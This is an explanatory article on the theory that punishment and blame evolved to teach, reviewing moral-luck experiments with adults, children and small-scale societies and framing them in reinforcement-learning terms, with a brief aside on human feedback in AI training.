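# Punishment and blame as teaching signals for reinforcement learners

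## What is the theory that punishment is built to teach?

Moral luck is the practice of judging people differently because of factors beyond their control. Suppose two equally drunk drivers fall asleep at the wheel, and one hits a tree while the other hits and kills a child. The psychologist Fiery Cushman used a similar pair in a research proposal, which the grants database Grantome reproduces. The driver who hit the tree can expect an expensive ticket and a suspended licence, while the driver who killed the child can face years in prison, even though they behaved identically. Cushman and colleagues explain this difference by proposing that people punish to change others' behaviour, and that human intuitions about punishment have come to fit how other people learn.

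### Luck in how things turn out

Treating the two drivers differently is puzzling because it conflicts with what philosophers call the control principle, which most people also accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines it as the principle that people can be morally assessed only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. Two people therefore deserve the same assessment if every difference between them is outside their control. This seems right in everyday cases. For example, someone who steps on your toes because a third person pushed her is not to blame.

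Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the conflict famous in two papers in the 1970s. Williams introduced the phrase "moral luck" and expected it to sound like an oxymoron. Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, describes a truck driver who has failed to have his brakes checked. If nothing runs into the road, he can reproach himself only for slight negligence. If a child runs out and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for a death, although he was no more negligent and had no control over where the child ran. A driver who was not at fault would also feel terrible about the death, but would have nothing to blame himself for. Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence and attempted crimes, overall culpability seems to be the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. This product is zero when there is no fault, and otherwise increases with the harm.

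Nagel argues that this is not just shock at a bad result, because people can state the verdict in advance. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while still on the stairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it has not. Adam Smith had noticed two centuries earlier that such judgments persist. He thought that everyone accepts the rule of judging by intention in the abstract, but that hardly anyone's feelings follow it in a particular case.

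Nagel counted four kinds of luck. A person can be lucky in character, in the circumstances they meet, in the prior causes that determine what they do, and in how their actions turn out. Only the last, which philosophers call resultant luck, is at issue here. Martin and Cushman (2016), in *Why we forgive what can’t be controlled*, also consider only resultant luck, since psychologists have mostly studied that kind. Philosophers ask whether it can ever be correct to blame the unlucky driver more, but a psychologist can leave that open and ask why people do it. It is fairly well established that they do. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, found that players penalised one another for unlucky rolls even in a dice game for small sums.

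### The broken plate

Cushman's simplest example is a child who breaks a plate while setting the table. It was an accident, but a mild scolding might still help her be more careful next time.

The theory generalises from the example of the plate. Punishing someone takes effort and risks retaliation, so it benefits the punisher only if the target learns from it and behaves better afterwards. Over many generations, natural selection should therefore have favoured people who felt the urge to punish mainly when punishment would teach. People's intuitions about punishment should then match the abilities and limits of human learners. For example, if people learn well from being punished for accidents, the theory would explain why people are disposed to punish accidents.

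Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, call an accident a "teachable moment". Punishing a partner who harms you unintentionally can still push them towards less harmful conduct. The doctoral dissertation *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018) states more bluntly that moral luck is simply a consequence of the purpose of punishment.

The argument depends on its premise about learning, which is not obvious. A parent could instead scold the child for carrying plates carelessly, whether or not one breaks. The child would seem to learn more from that, because she would be scolded for every careless trip and not just the unlucky ones. In the grant proposal, Cushman treated this as an open empirical question and planned to settle it with games of dice and darts, in which players would be punished for either their results or their intentions.

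The theory also makes a prediction about when people will not punish, which could prove it wrong. A person who drops a plate during a seizure could not have done otherwise, and scolding will not prevent the next seizure. The theory therefore predicts that punishers will let that accident go but still penalise a person who merely slips.

### What punishers want and what punishment does

The theory does not require punishers to intend to teach. People eat sweet things because they taste good, and they taste good because sugar fed our ancestors. Martin and Cushman similarly accept that people's motives for punishing are largely retributive, in that people think the offender has done harm and ought to suffer for it. But they think evolution has shaped this retributive impulse to favour, to some degree, occasions when punishment teaches.

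Martin and Cushman think this kind of impulse is useful in general, but that participants in their own experiment applied it where it had no use. A player chose between a die that usually split the money fairly and a die that usually favoured the player who rolled it. Someone who picked the fair die and then rolled a selfish split had already made the most generous choice available. There was nothing to teach that player, and a penalty might even make them less generous in future. Participants nevertheless let the result of the roll affect how much they gave or took away.

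It is reasonable to treat every pointless punishment as a misfire, but then no single case can count against the theory. The evidence has to come from patterns, such as whether people punish less across whole classes of cases in which the target could not learn.

Some people punish to teach as well as for retribution, even early in life. Medical Xpress (2020) reported an experiment in which retribution was a strong motive for young children, but they were also 24% more likely to punish when they knew that the wrongdoer would hear the reason. The theory is consistent with this finding but doesn't depend on it.

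The theory is primarily about intuitions rather than institutions. *Punishment in Humans* (Cushman, 2015) treats courts, churches and classrooms as later cultural inventions that make new use of evolved intuitions about what people deserve. The theory therefore most directly explains the sense that this drunk driver deserves more punishment than the one who hit the tree, and only indirectly explains the prison sentence.

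### How a learner uses a scolding

Cushman draws on reinforcement learning, a field of both computer science and psychology, to ask what a target can learn from punishment. A reinforcement learner, such as the child with the plates, is an agent that changes its behaviour according to the rewards and punishments that follow its actions.

Suppose she can carry all the plates in one tall stack or make two trips. Her *policy* is the rule by which she chooses in each situation. It can involve chance, so she might take the tall stack four times out of five when she is in a hurry. *Reward* is what she receives at a given step. The field nearly always expresses it as a single number, with punishments as low or negative values. Finishing early earns her a small reward, and a scolding subtracts somewhat more. *Value* is the total future reward she expects from an action or a situation. Picking up the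 tall stack brings no immediate reward, so its value depends on what tends to happen between the cupboard and the table.

A child who offered to set the table breaks a plate, and a parent scolds her. She has to work out which of her choices was responsible. Computer scientists call this the problem of *credit assignment*, and the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning Problem* gives "blame attribution" as another name for it. She may have stacked the plates too high, carried them with wet hands, or glanced at the television on the way. She can't tell which from the scolding alone. She might even conclude that the mistake was offering to set the table, in which case the parent has taught her to stop helping.

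Learners can use the scolding in two quite different ways. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each experience. The simplest rule is

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}}),$$

where $V$ is the stored value, $r$ is the reward just received and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the learner adjusts. The bracket is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner got and what it expected. Let the tall stack have a stored value of 1 and the two trips a value of 0.5, and let the scolding count as −4. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the value of the tall stack falls to 1 + 0.2 × (−4 − 1) = 0, and the next evening the child makes two trips. Nothing in the sum refers to wobbling crockery or to the parent's reasons. There is also no term for luck. Had the same stack reached the table safely, its value would not have fallen.

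This one-step rule leaves out the delay between the choice at the cupboard and the scolding at the table. Model-free learners can handle the delay by treating arrival in a situation of known value as if it were a reward. This method works, but it takes repetition. The walk with a tall stack acquires a low value first. On later evenings, picking up the stack also acquires a low value because it leads to the walk.

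A *model-based* learner instead predicts consequences with a model of the world. The child knows that tall stacks wobble, that china breaks and that parents dislike broken china, so she compares her options and picks the one with the best expected result. *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality* (Cushman, 2015) describes the same contrast as one between habit and planning. Planning is slower and takes more mental work, but it adapts at once when circumstances change. If the family buys plastic plates, a child who plans can go back to the tall stack that evening, while a child with only stored values will keep making two trips until she happens to try the stack again and nothing bad follows. People do both, and what they work out or hear from others can also change their stored values.

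Cushman's account of moral judgment uses this distinction to explain why people condemn some acts almost regardless of their consequences. The best-known case is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would approve of flipping a switch to divert it towards one person, but few would approve of pushing one person in front of it to stop it. The predicted outcome is the same in both versions, one death instead of five. On Cushman's account, only pushing has a low stored value, because pushing people has often led to tears and reprimands and flipping switches hasn't. The same idea would explain why people dislike pointing a replica gun at someone's face and pulling the trigger, even when they know nothing will come out.

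Cushman calls the two kinds of value action-based and outcome-based. "Outcome" here means a consequence that someone predicts before acting, whereas moral luck concerns a consequence that has already occurred. Reprimands, a form of punishment, help to create the stored values. A scolding can leave a child with a sense that some act is bad, even if she doesn't understand why or agree.

*Evaluative feedback* is a reward or punishment, such as a scolding, that one agent gives to change what another does in future. A parent who scolds a child only when she breaks a plate is giving *outcome-based feedback*, which depends on what happened. Scolding her for carrying a tall stack of plates, whether or not one breaks, is *policy-based feedback*, which depends on how good her way of choosing was, given what she could have known. Cushman's theory has to explain why people so often give outcome-based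 feedback.

### Correcting a partner or leaving one

People can punish a partner who causes harm, but they can also stop dealing with that partner. Biologists distinguish *partner control*, which means changing a partner's behaviour by reward and punishment, from *partner choice*, which means deciding whether to keep dealing with that partner. Martin et al. (2022) describe partner choice as taking place in a "biological market", where people can leave or reject bad partners and attract good ones. The two overlap somewhat, because the prospect of losing partners also gives people a reason to behave well.

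The two responses seem to go with different expectations. Martin and Cushman cite work by Krasnow and colleagues, who found that people who punish a partner for cheating them tend to go back to cooperating, and trust that partner as much as one who never cheated. People who don't punish the cheating tend to avoid the partner afterwards. Punishers therefore seem to expect the punishment to work.

This gives Cushman a way to test the theory. Someone choosing a partner needs to predict behaviour, and a person's intentions are a better guide to that than their accidents. Deciding that the child is a bad person because she broke a plate would teach her nothing and would predict little about her. If luck in results affects judgment because punishment has to teach, it should affect decisions to punish and hardly affect judgments of character or choices of partner. If people are simply bad at ignoring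 a vivid harm, it should affect all three. Judgments of wrongness already suggest some such division, since they depend much more on what the agent believed and wanted than on what happened, according to Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*.

AI developers also use human ratings as a teaching signal, most prominently in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It therefore matters whether raters react to an episode's outcome or to the policy that produced it.

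## How much do outcomes count when people blame and punish?

Experiments on adults mostly support the prediction that luck affects punishment more than other moral judgments, but the size of the effect depends a good deal on what the experimenter asks and what the punisher can do.

### Wrongness and punishment

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) uses short stories about people who might hurt someone. In one, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds the pieces. The versions differ in whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the welding will burn it, and whether it does. In the versions without a burn, the partner happens to let go in time.

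Each participant read eight stories. Each story had eight versions, and participants saw a different version each time, so nobody saw both a lucky and an unlucky outcome of the same story. The effect of luck shrinks when people see both cases side by side. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the act was, whether it was permissible, how much blame the person deserved, or how much punishment the person deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each factor explained.

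| Question | Belief that harm would follow | Desire for harm | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The actual harm explained about seven times as much of the variation in blame and punishment as in wrongness. What Jenny believed was still the largest factor for all four questions. These shares overstate how predictable people are, because Cushman averaged the ratings of each version before calculating them, which removes most of the disagreement between individuals.

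The factors had roughly additive effects on blame. A burn raised blame by a similar amount whether or not Jenny had meant to cause it, and people gave her some blame even when she had neither wanted nor expected it. If culpability were fault multiplied by harm, as Nagel suggested, a burn would add no blame when Jenny was not at fault. Either people blame those who are not at fault, or they assumed that Jenny had been careless.

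Judgments of character also depend mainly on mental states, according to Kupfer et al. In an example they give, people think a chief executive who asks for a marble table engraved with their own likeness has a worse character than one who asks for a cash bonus, although they call neither request wrong.

### A coincidence that lets the culprit off

Cushman also found a stranger effect of outcomes, which he called "blame blocking". A runner named Brown wrongly believes that his rival Smith is fatally allergic to poppy seeds, and sprinkles some on Smith's salad. In one version of the story, Smith finishes the salad and is fine. In the other, the salad also contains hazelnuts, to which Smith really is allergic, and he dies. Brown's act and intention are the same in both versions, and he harms nobody in either.

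Two hundred people read each version and chose a prison sentence for Brown. When Smith lived, 19.5% gave Brown no prison time, compared with 34.5% when the hazelnuts killed Smith. In a second sample of 100 people per version, the figures were 16% and 45%. Among people who gave Brown prison time, the sentences were about equally long in both versions.

To explain this, Cushman proposes that people judge in two competing ways. They can start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, or start from an act and ask what the person intended. When Smith dies, people who look for the cause find that the hazelnuts killed him, and some clear Brown without considering his intention. When nobody is hurt, there is no cause to look for, so people judge Brown by his intention.

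A simpler explanation is that some readers thought the question was about Smith's death, for which Brown was not responsible. Prochownik and Cushman (2019) tested this in *Outcomes Speak Louder than Actions?*. They first gave 1,280 people one of sixteen stories about attempted injury or damage to property, and told half of them to consider "the complete set of behaviors and facts". The instruction made no difference, and a coincidental harm still lowered punishment. They then gave 840 people the story of the runners and asked those who had read about the death how they had understood the question. About a fifth had thought only of the death. Excluding these people made the effect smaller but still clear, with 28% giving no punishment when Smith died and 18% when he lived.

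However, the effect nearly vanished among people who had thought only of the attempted poisoning. Of these, 22% gave no punishment, and the difference from 18% could be due to chance. Blame blocking therefore seems to happen only when people have the death in mind as they judge the attempt. Prochownik and Cushman leave two other explanations open. People may think the attempt made no difference because Smith would have died anyway, or the hazelnuts may distract them.

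The teaching theory would not have predicted blame blocking, because Brown needs to learn not to poison people whether or not Smith is allergic to hazelnuts. The theory can still fit the result if people follow a rough rule, such as finding a harm and punishing whoever caused it, that usually teaches well but fails in unusual cases.

Other evidence suggests that people have to overcome a first reaction to harm. Kupfer et al. describe experiments in which people judged accidents more harshly while doing a second mental task, even though they could still tell that the harm was accidental. The extra task did not change how they judged failed attempts, where there was no harm to react to.

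### Paying for an unlucky roll

In the dice game of Cushman and colleagues, participants could take real money from someone, rather than only saying what they would do after reading a story. One player divided $10 with another by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. The first die gave the roller everything on a 1, 2, 3 or 4, split the money equally on a 5, and gave the other player everything on a 6. The second die usually split the money equally, and the third usually gave everything to the other player. The choice of die therefore showed what the roller wanted, but any die could produce any of the three splits.

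The other player could add up to $9 to the roller's payoff or take up to $9 away, at no cost to themselves. These players wrote down a response to each of the nine combinations of die and split before learning which had occurred. The experimenters carried out the responses in only one game in ten, so that fear of punishment would give rollers little reason to play fair.

Of the 30 players who responded to a choice of dice, 11 based their response only on the split and 14 on both the split and the die. None based it only on the die, and the other five gave the full $9 every time. On average, players left the roller with $4.29 less after a selfish split than after an equal one, and with $1.47 less when the roller had chosen the selfish die instead of the fair one. The result of the roll therefore affected the roller's money almost three times as much as the choice of die did, although in the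 stories belief had mattered more than harm.

Some of these players may just have been evening out the money. To measure this, the experimenters ran another 30 pairs in which the roller had no choice and rolled a single die that made all three splits equally likely. Players still left the roller with $2.17 less after a selfish split than after an equal one. About half of the $4.29 therefore did not depend on the roller's choice. The remaining $2.12 appeared only when the roller had some control over the result.

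The teaching theory can explain this remainder, because there is no point in teaching someone who cannot affect the roll. Cushman and colleagues suggested this, and also that judging by results protects people from partners who lie about their intentions. The players were anonymous, met only once and knew which die the roller had picked, so neither reason applied in the game. On this view, players who punished by results were acting on an impulse that is useful in other settings.

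Players treated good luck differently. They gave about $2.50 more for a generous split than for an equal one, whether or not the roller had chosen the die. Cushman and colleagues think this may be because an equal split is already good enough, so the player sees nothing to correct.

### Punishing a partner or switching

Martin and Cushman used a simpler version of the game to compare punishing with leaving. The stake was $4, and the selfish die and the fair die each gave its usual result two times in three. One group of 31 responders could add or subtract up to $2. The other group of 31 could either keep the same roller for a second round or switch to a new one.

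Among the responders who could punish or reward, 14 took the roller's choice of die into account and 14 took the result of the roll into account; some did both. In a regression, the choice and the result had the same weight, 0.61. Among those who could switch, 24 took the choice of die into account and only 8 took the result into account.

A general bias would not explain this difference. If losing the money made people angry, or convinced them that the roller was greedy, they should have wanted to get away from the roller as well as take the roller's money. But most of the responders who could switch partners ignored the result, which suggests that luck affects punishment because of something particular to punishing.

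The evidence for the difference is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Twelve of the 31 responders who could punish gave the same response to everything, and nine of these always gave the full $2. Among all responders, 45% of the punishing group and 26% of the switching group took the result into account, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the people who never varied their response, the figures are 74% and 29%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Martin and Cushman also asked the rollers how they would have responded. With those answers included, the difference was unlikely to be due to chance whether or not the people who never varied their response were counted.

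The comparison between fining and switching partners is also confounded, because only a fine lets a responder even out the money. In the earlier game, evening out the money accounted for about half of the effect of a bad roll. Martin and Cushman had no condition in which the roller lacked a choice, so they could not subtract that part of the effect here.

Their pilot study raises a further difficulty. Responders who could punish had to play a second round with the same roller, and almost none of them punished or rewarded anyone, even though teaching the roller would have helped them in that second round. They told the experimenters that they feared retaliation.

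The threat that responders would leave may also have taught rollers to choose the fair die. When responders could switch partners, 14 of 27 rollers chose it, compared with five of 28 when responders could fine them. The comparison wasn't even, because the fines were small and the experimenters imposed them only one time in twelve. Still, the result suggests that people can change a partner's behaviour without punishing.

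### When effort is in plain view

An employer usually can't see how hard someone has worked, so it's reasonable to treat a poor result as a sign of poor effort. In an experiment by Brownback and Kuhn (2019), reported in *Understanding outcome bias*, some participants (the principals) saw exactly how much effort others (the agents) had made on their behalf. The principals didn't need to infer effort from results, but their judgments still depended on luck.

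Brownback and Kuhn then tried two remedies. They let participants control the information about luck, but principals did not avoid it, and agents used their control to reduce their punishments. Having independent third parties do the judging didn't help either. In the dice games, the people who punished had lost money themselves, but outcomes seem to affect punishment even when the punisher isn't the victim.

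However, Brownback and Kuhn found that judging people by luck weakens their incentive to make an effort. Someone who may be punished for a bad result however hard they work has less reason to work hard. If so, punishing outcomes taught these agents less well than punishing low effort would have, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people punish outcomes because it teaches.

In a model by the economist Moritz Loewenfeld, bonuses based on outcomes teach the wrong lesson rather than just a weaker one. In one example with three equally likely situations, one gamble pays $3, $1 and $2, and another pays $0, $2 and $3. The first gamble is better because its prizes are the same except that the lowest is $1 instead of $0. But the second pays more in two of the three situations, so a principal who gives a bonus when the chosen gamble pays more than the other will usually reward an agent for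 picking the worse gamble. Loewenfeld designed an experiment around choices of this kind, in which the principal knows both what the agent chose and what happened.

In *Outcome bias*, Brownback (2025) plans a follow-up experiment that could help separate the teaching theory from a general bias. It would measure whether a bad result also changes how people see the agent in other areas of life. A general bias would predict such a change, which the teaching theory gives no reason to expect.

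### Children

Young children seem to judge almost entirely by results. The psychologist Jean Piaget reported in 1932 that they think making a large ink stain by accident is worse than making a small one on purpose, while older children think the opposite.

Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, asked whether children separate naughtiness from punishment as adults do. They tested 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. In one story, a boy throws a ball towards the box where it belongs and accidentally breaks his mother's mirror. In another, a boy throws the ball at the mirror to break it, but it lands in the box. Counting only the first question each child answered, 53% would punish the boy who broke the mirror by accident, but only 34% called him naughty. For the boy who tried to break the mirror and failed, 56%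 would punish him and 77% called him naughty.

The four-year-olds did not make this distinction. It appeared at five and grew each year up to eight. Cushman and colleagues think that children first learn to judge naughtiness by intention, and that this then holds back their urge to punish accidents.

Children also seem to treat punishing and choosing partners differently. Martin, Leddy and colleagues, in *An Earlier Role for Intent in Children’s Partner Choice Versus Punishment*, gave similar stories to 166 children aged four to nine. They asked whether a boy's mother should take away his dessert, or whether another child should invite him to join a hockey team. Four- and five-year-olds tended to favour punishing accidents, while eight- and nine-year-olds tended to oppose it. Only the oldest group clearly favoured punishing failed attempts to do harm. But at every age, children preferred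 inviting someone else to inviting a boy who had tried to do harm, and they had no clear preference about a boy who had caused an accident. Finding the adult pattern this early suggests that it does not come only from long experience of courts and workplaces.

The four- and five-year-olds in Martin and colleagues' study did not clearly reject a boy who had meant to do harm and succeeded, which is odd if they were choosing by intention. Answering one kind of question also changed how children answered the other kind, so Martin and colleagues based their main analysis on the first half of each session. *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* reports nearly the reverse for three- and four-year-olds, who relied on intention when judging who was nice and who deserved punishment, but did so less consistently when saying which puppet they liked.

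A more basic objection is that the usual stories make children look more interested in results than they are. In *The Development of Intention-Based Morality*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt reused stories from two older studies. In one story, Ethan wants to give his friend a puppy, but the shopkeeper puts a big spider in the box by mistake. The older studies had asked children whether it was okay to give the present. Nobes and other colleagues had already found that children pay more attention to intention when asked instead whether Ethan is good, bad or just okay.

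In an experiment with 75 children and adults, Nobes and colleagues added a check that participants knew what Ethan had intended just before they were asked for a judgment. In another, with 99, they also explained how he had been careful. On a scale from 0 to 2, people punished failed attempts more than accidents by 0.33 in the earlier study, 0.58 with the check, and 0.78 with both the check and the explanation. With both, even the four- and five-year-olds based punishment mainly on intention, and children from about five did so as much as adults.

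Children may also have been thinking about what parents can know, since a mother who comes home to a broken mirror can't see what her son intended. In the second experiment, 85 of the participants' punishment judgments still followed the result. When the researchers asked what the parents should do if they found out what the child had been trying to do, participants changed 65 of them. The question might also just have reminded participants of the intention.

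These findings show that young children don't simply ignore intentions, though the youngest still gave results more weight than adults did. Both changes also affected judgments about punishment but not about whether Ethan was good or bad, so the two kinds of judgment again differed. Kupfer et al. conclude that carelessness matters more than intention to young children, and also to people over about 60, who condemn accidents more than younger adults do. If they are right, people who seem to be punishing bad luck are sometimes punishing suspected carelessness.

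### Other societies

Nearly all of these participants lived in the United States or Britain. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett and colleagues, 2016) is the main comparison across societies. Barrett and colleagues used the same method in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and growers, and in two Western ones, Los Angeles and a rural community in Ukraine. According to Live Science's *Right or Wrong?*, the study had 322 participants on six continents. The stories were about physical harm, poisoning, theft and broken food taboos.

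Participants in the two Western communities paid more attention to intentions than those in the other eight. In some cases, intentions made no difference. The samples averaged about 32 people per society, so the figures for any one place are rough, but the variation between societies is too wide to assume that the percentages from Cushman's stories apply to people in general.

Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, point out that people everywhere judge by actions and results alone in some contexts. Kupfer et al. add that every society in the 2016 study gave intentions more weight in some situations than in others. It would therefore be wrong to divide societies into those that care about intentions and those that don't.

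Kupfer et al. think one reason for the variation is how freely people can change partners. Where kinship or obligation settles whom people deal with, knowing who has good intentions is less useful because people can't leave those who don't. They then have to rely more on punishment to prevent harm, and punishing by results may be enough. This fits the distinction between partner control and partner choice well. But Kupfer et al. also say that people rely on results when intentions are hard to discover or when a threat makes mistakes more harmful, and either could produce the same differences between societies without any teaching.

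## Does punishment follow what the culprit can learn?

If people punish accidents because punishment teaches, they should go easier on a culprit who has no way to improve. Cushman and colleagues have looked for this leniency in accidents that the culprit could not help and in lapses of memory and attention. They have also compared victims' and onlookers' reasons for punishing. Their results mostly agree with the theory, but they come from people who punish, so they don't test the theory's claim about how people learn.

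### The argument step by step

Cushman's chapter *The Role of Learning in Punishment, Prosociality, and Human Uniqueness* (2013) is devoted to this subject, and Martin and Cushman state the argument briefly in their paper on punishing and leaving. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. Punishing is costly, and the punisher recovers the cost only if the culprit behaves better afterwards.
2. A culprit who meant no harm has no bad intention to correct, but may still need to take more care, or may not know that they are doing harm.
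3. Punishing an accident can therefore be worth the cost, which is what makes the accident a "teachable moment".
4. If the culprit cannot change, punishment brings no benefit and the urge to punish should be weaker.

Anger may be unnecessary when people don't know that they are doing harm. For example, a housemate may not know that she wakes you whenever she comes home late and shuts the front door. Angry words the next morning would probably get her to shut it gently, but so would a polite request, which is less likely to start a quarrel.

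Cushman thinks the urge to punish accidents may be older than language. He gave The World (2015) the example of a daughter who is too young to talk and spills a glass of milk on the carpet. The spill is an accident, but a parent who shows no annoyance misses a chance to teach her. The example also suggests why a punisher might wait until something goes wrong. If the parent scolded her for holding the glass loosely, she could not tell that her grip was the problem, but they can both see spilled milk.

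If this guess about prehistory is right, the urge is no longer needed for its main use. Parents can explain to an older child what she did wrong, or warn her before she spills anything.

The argument also has to explain why people punish accidents without calling them wrong. In a talk, *Two Functions of Morality*, Cushman (2013) distinguished deciding what to punish in others from deciding what to do oneself. Someone deciding what to do can only go by what they expect to happen, so it makes sense for judgments of wrongness to ignore luck. A punisher already knows the outcome and wants to affect what another person does next.

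### Accidents the culprit couldn't help

Martin and Cushman tested the last step of the argument with stories in which someone does the right thing and it goes badly. In one, a doctor can give a patient with hearing problems either a treatment with a 66% chance of a full recovery or one with a 33% chance. The doctor has a selfish reason to want the treatment to fail, because a failure would let him publish a prestigious paper.

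In one version, the doctor chooses the better treatment. In the other, he learns, while still deciding, that the patient is allergic to the worse treatment, so he has to use the better one. The patient does not recover in either version. The theory predicts that people will punish the doctor less when he had no choice.

Martin and Cushman recruited Americans online for four main experiments and gave each person several stories with the same structure. The table shows average ratings on scales from 1 to 9. A punishment rating of 1 means no punishment, and a higher character rating means a worse character.

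| What people rated | Culprit had a choice | Culprit had no choice |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment, first experiment | 2.93 | 2.43 |
| Punishment, second experiment | 2.73 | 2.33 |
| Punishment, third experiment | 2.43 | 2.13 |
| Punishment, fourth experiment | 2.53 | 2.18 |
| Role in causing the harm, second experiment | 3.64 | 2.93 |
| Bad character, fourth experiment | 3.23 | 3.99 |

In all four experiments, people punished the culprit less when the culprit had no choice. The differences were small, though none is likely to be due to chance. In the first experiment, people punished more after a bad outcome, and removing the choice cut that increase by about 40%, so they only partly excused culprits who had no choice.

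Martin and Cushman expected a small effect, because they had removed only the alternative and left the culprit's mind intact. They could have used something more drastic, such as the brain tumour found in Charles Whitman, who murdered his wife and mother in 1966 and then shot dozens of people from a clock tower. But readers might then blame the tumour, and the experiment would no longer isolate the effect of control.

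People thought the doctor who chose the better treatment had a better character than the doctor who had no choice, presumably because he had passed up a selfish alternative, but they also punished him more. If a bad outcome simply made everything about a person look worse, they should have thought less of his character too. Martin and Cushman think people punished him more because they saw him as more of a cause of the harm. In the second experiment, people did rate him as more of a cause, but not clearly as intending more harm. When a follow-up let people say that he had intended a good result, they credited him with better intentions than the doctor who had no choice.

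However, it is hard to see what punishment would teach the doctor who chose the treatment that was twice as likely to work. If punishment changes his next choice, it can only push him towards the worse treatment.

Martin and Cushman's third experiment makes this problem clearer by replacing the worse treatment with a placebo that could not have cured the patient, so the doctor had no better option. People still punished him more when he chose the real treatment than when he had to use it because the hospital had run out of placebos.

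People therefore seem to respond to whether the culprit had a choice, even when there is nothing for the culprit to learn. They could be using a rough rule that usually picks out people who can improve. But under the control principle, which has nothing to do with teaching, people are also less responsible for what they were forced to do. The theory could have failed this test, so passing is some evidence for it, but the test does little to distinguish the theory from ordinary ideas about responsibility.

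### Forgetting

Negligence is a better test because the two ideas make different predictions about it. Nobody chooses to forget something, so a rule that excuses whatever people didn't choose would excuse forgetting. But if punishment can make people remember next time, the teaching theory predicts that people will punish forgetting.

*They Should Have Known Better* opens with a story that Martin and Cushman gave to people online. Cynthia is driving her two brothers home when the younger one asks her to drive through a huge pile of leaves at the side of the road. She does, and kills two children who were hiding in it. It apparently never occurred to her that children play in leaves, so she did not weigh the risk.

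Sarin and Cushman (2024) argue in *One thought too few* that people hold someone like this directly responsible for the failure to think. They accept that other explanations cover many cases of negligence. People may be reacting to the bad outcome, inferring that the culprit is a careless person, or blaming an earlier decision, such as choosing to drive while tired. But they think these explanations leave out some cases, in which people punish the culprit simply for not thinking of an important risk.

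They then ask why anyone would punish a mental event that the culprit did not control. They answer that punishment can affect which thoughts come to mind without the culprit deciding anything. Suppose a cook is scolded furiously for going out with a pan still on the stove. The next time she reaches for her coat, she may think of the pan. She didn't decide to remember it, and she couldn't have decided to at that moment without already thinking of it.

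If this is right, choice does not determine whether punishment can teach. A person can learn from being punished for something they never chose, as long as the punishment changes what they notice or remember. Punishing someone for having a seizure would not teach them to avoid another.

In *Why do we punish negligent behaviors?*, Sarin and Cushman report three studies of how people respond to negligence. In the first, people punished negligent agents whether or not any harm occurred. In the second, they punished careful agents who caused harm less than negligent agents who caused none. In the third, people thought a punishment for harmful negligence had succeeded if the culprit stopped being negligent, but not if only the harm stopped.

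The third study comes closest to the theory because it concerns what people think punishment is for. People wanted the culprit to behave differently, not just to have better luck.

The first two studies support the idea that people punish to teach, but they complicate the explanation of moral luck. Punishers in both studies gave policy-based feedback, punishing negligence they could see even when it caused no accident. This suggests that a bad outcome matters most when carelessness is hard to see, although people may still punish harmless negligence less than harmful negligence.

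*Varieties of Negligence* (2026) proposes that people judge a failure of thought partly by whether the culprit lacked diligence. The teaching theory could accommodate this, because someone who forgot despite using a checklist and two alarms was already doing most of what a scolding might have got them to do.

### Victims and onlookers

Teaching the culprit a lesson benefits whoever deals with the culprit next. That is often the victim, who may have to go on living or working with the culprit. An onlooker who punishes the culprit may never deal with them, and then goes to the trouble of teaching a lesson that helps somebody else.

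Martin's dissertation, *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck*, predicts from this difference that victims should need no outside motive to punish, because better treatment in future is reward enough. Onlookers should need an outside motive, which other people could supply by punishing onlookers who do nothing. Martin tested this with both money games and stories. In each, as predicted, outside pressure supported punishment by onlookers but not by victims.

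Gibson (2026) discusses a similar proposal by Mameli, who thinks people feel "meta-anger" towards anyone who isn't angry at a wrongdoer. Where everyone expects anger, people see punishment as merited, and an onlooker who punishes is less likely to suffer for it.

Krasnow et al. (2016) think that onlookers have a selfish reason to step in. In the small communities of our ancestors, someone who mistreated another person might well mistreat you next, or someone you cared about. Krasnow et al. contrast this with the view that onlookers punish rule-breakers to keep society running, no matter how much doing so harms them.

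Their idea is compatible with teaching, because an onlooker who expects to be the next victim also gains if the wrongdoer learns. But it changes the prediction, because outside pressure should then matter less when the onlooker is likely to meet the wrongdoer again, and most between strangers. Comparing victims with onlookers in general would not reveal this difference.

The result for victims is also easy to explain without appealing to teaching. People who have just been harmed are usually angry, and angry people punish readily.

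### People mostly want offenders to suffer

Many people punish without thinking about what the offender will learn. Research by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, among others, indicates that people mainly want to give offenders what they deserve, and respond only weakly to facts that matter for deterrence. For example, someone who wanted to deter theft would set heavier penalties where thieves rarely get caught, because a rare penalty has to be large to discourage anyone. Most people pay more attention to how bad the theft was than to how likely thieves are to be caught.

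Martin and Cushman give two reasons why evolution might have favoured retribution over calculation. One is that a simple rule saves the time and effort of working out what a punishment will achieve.

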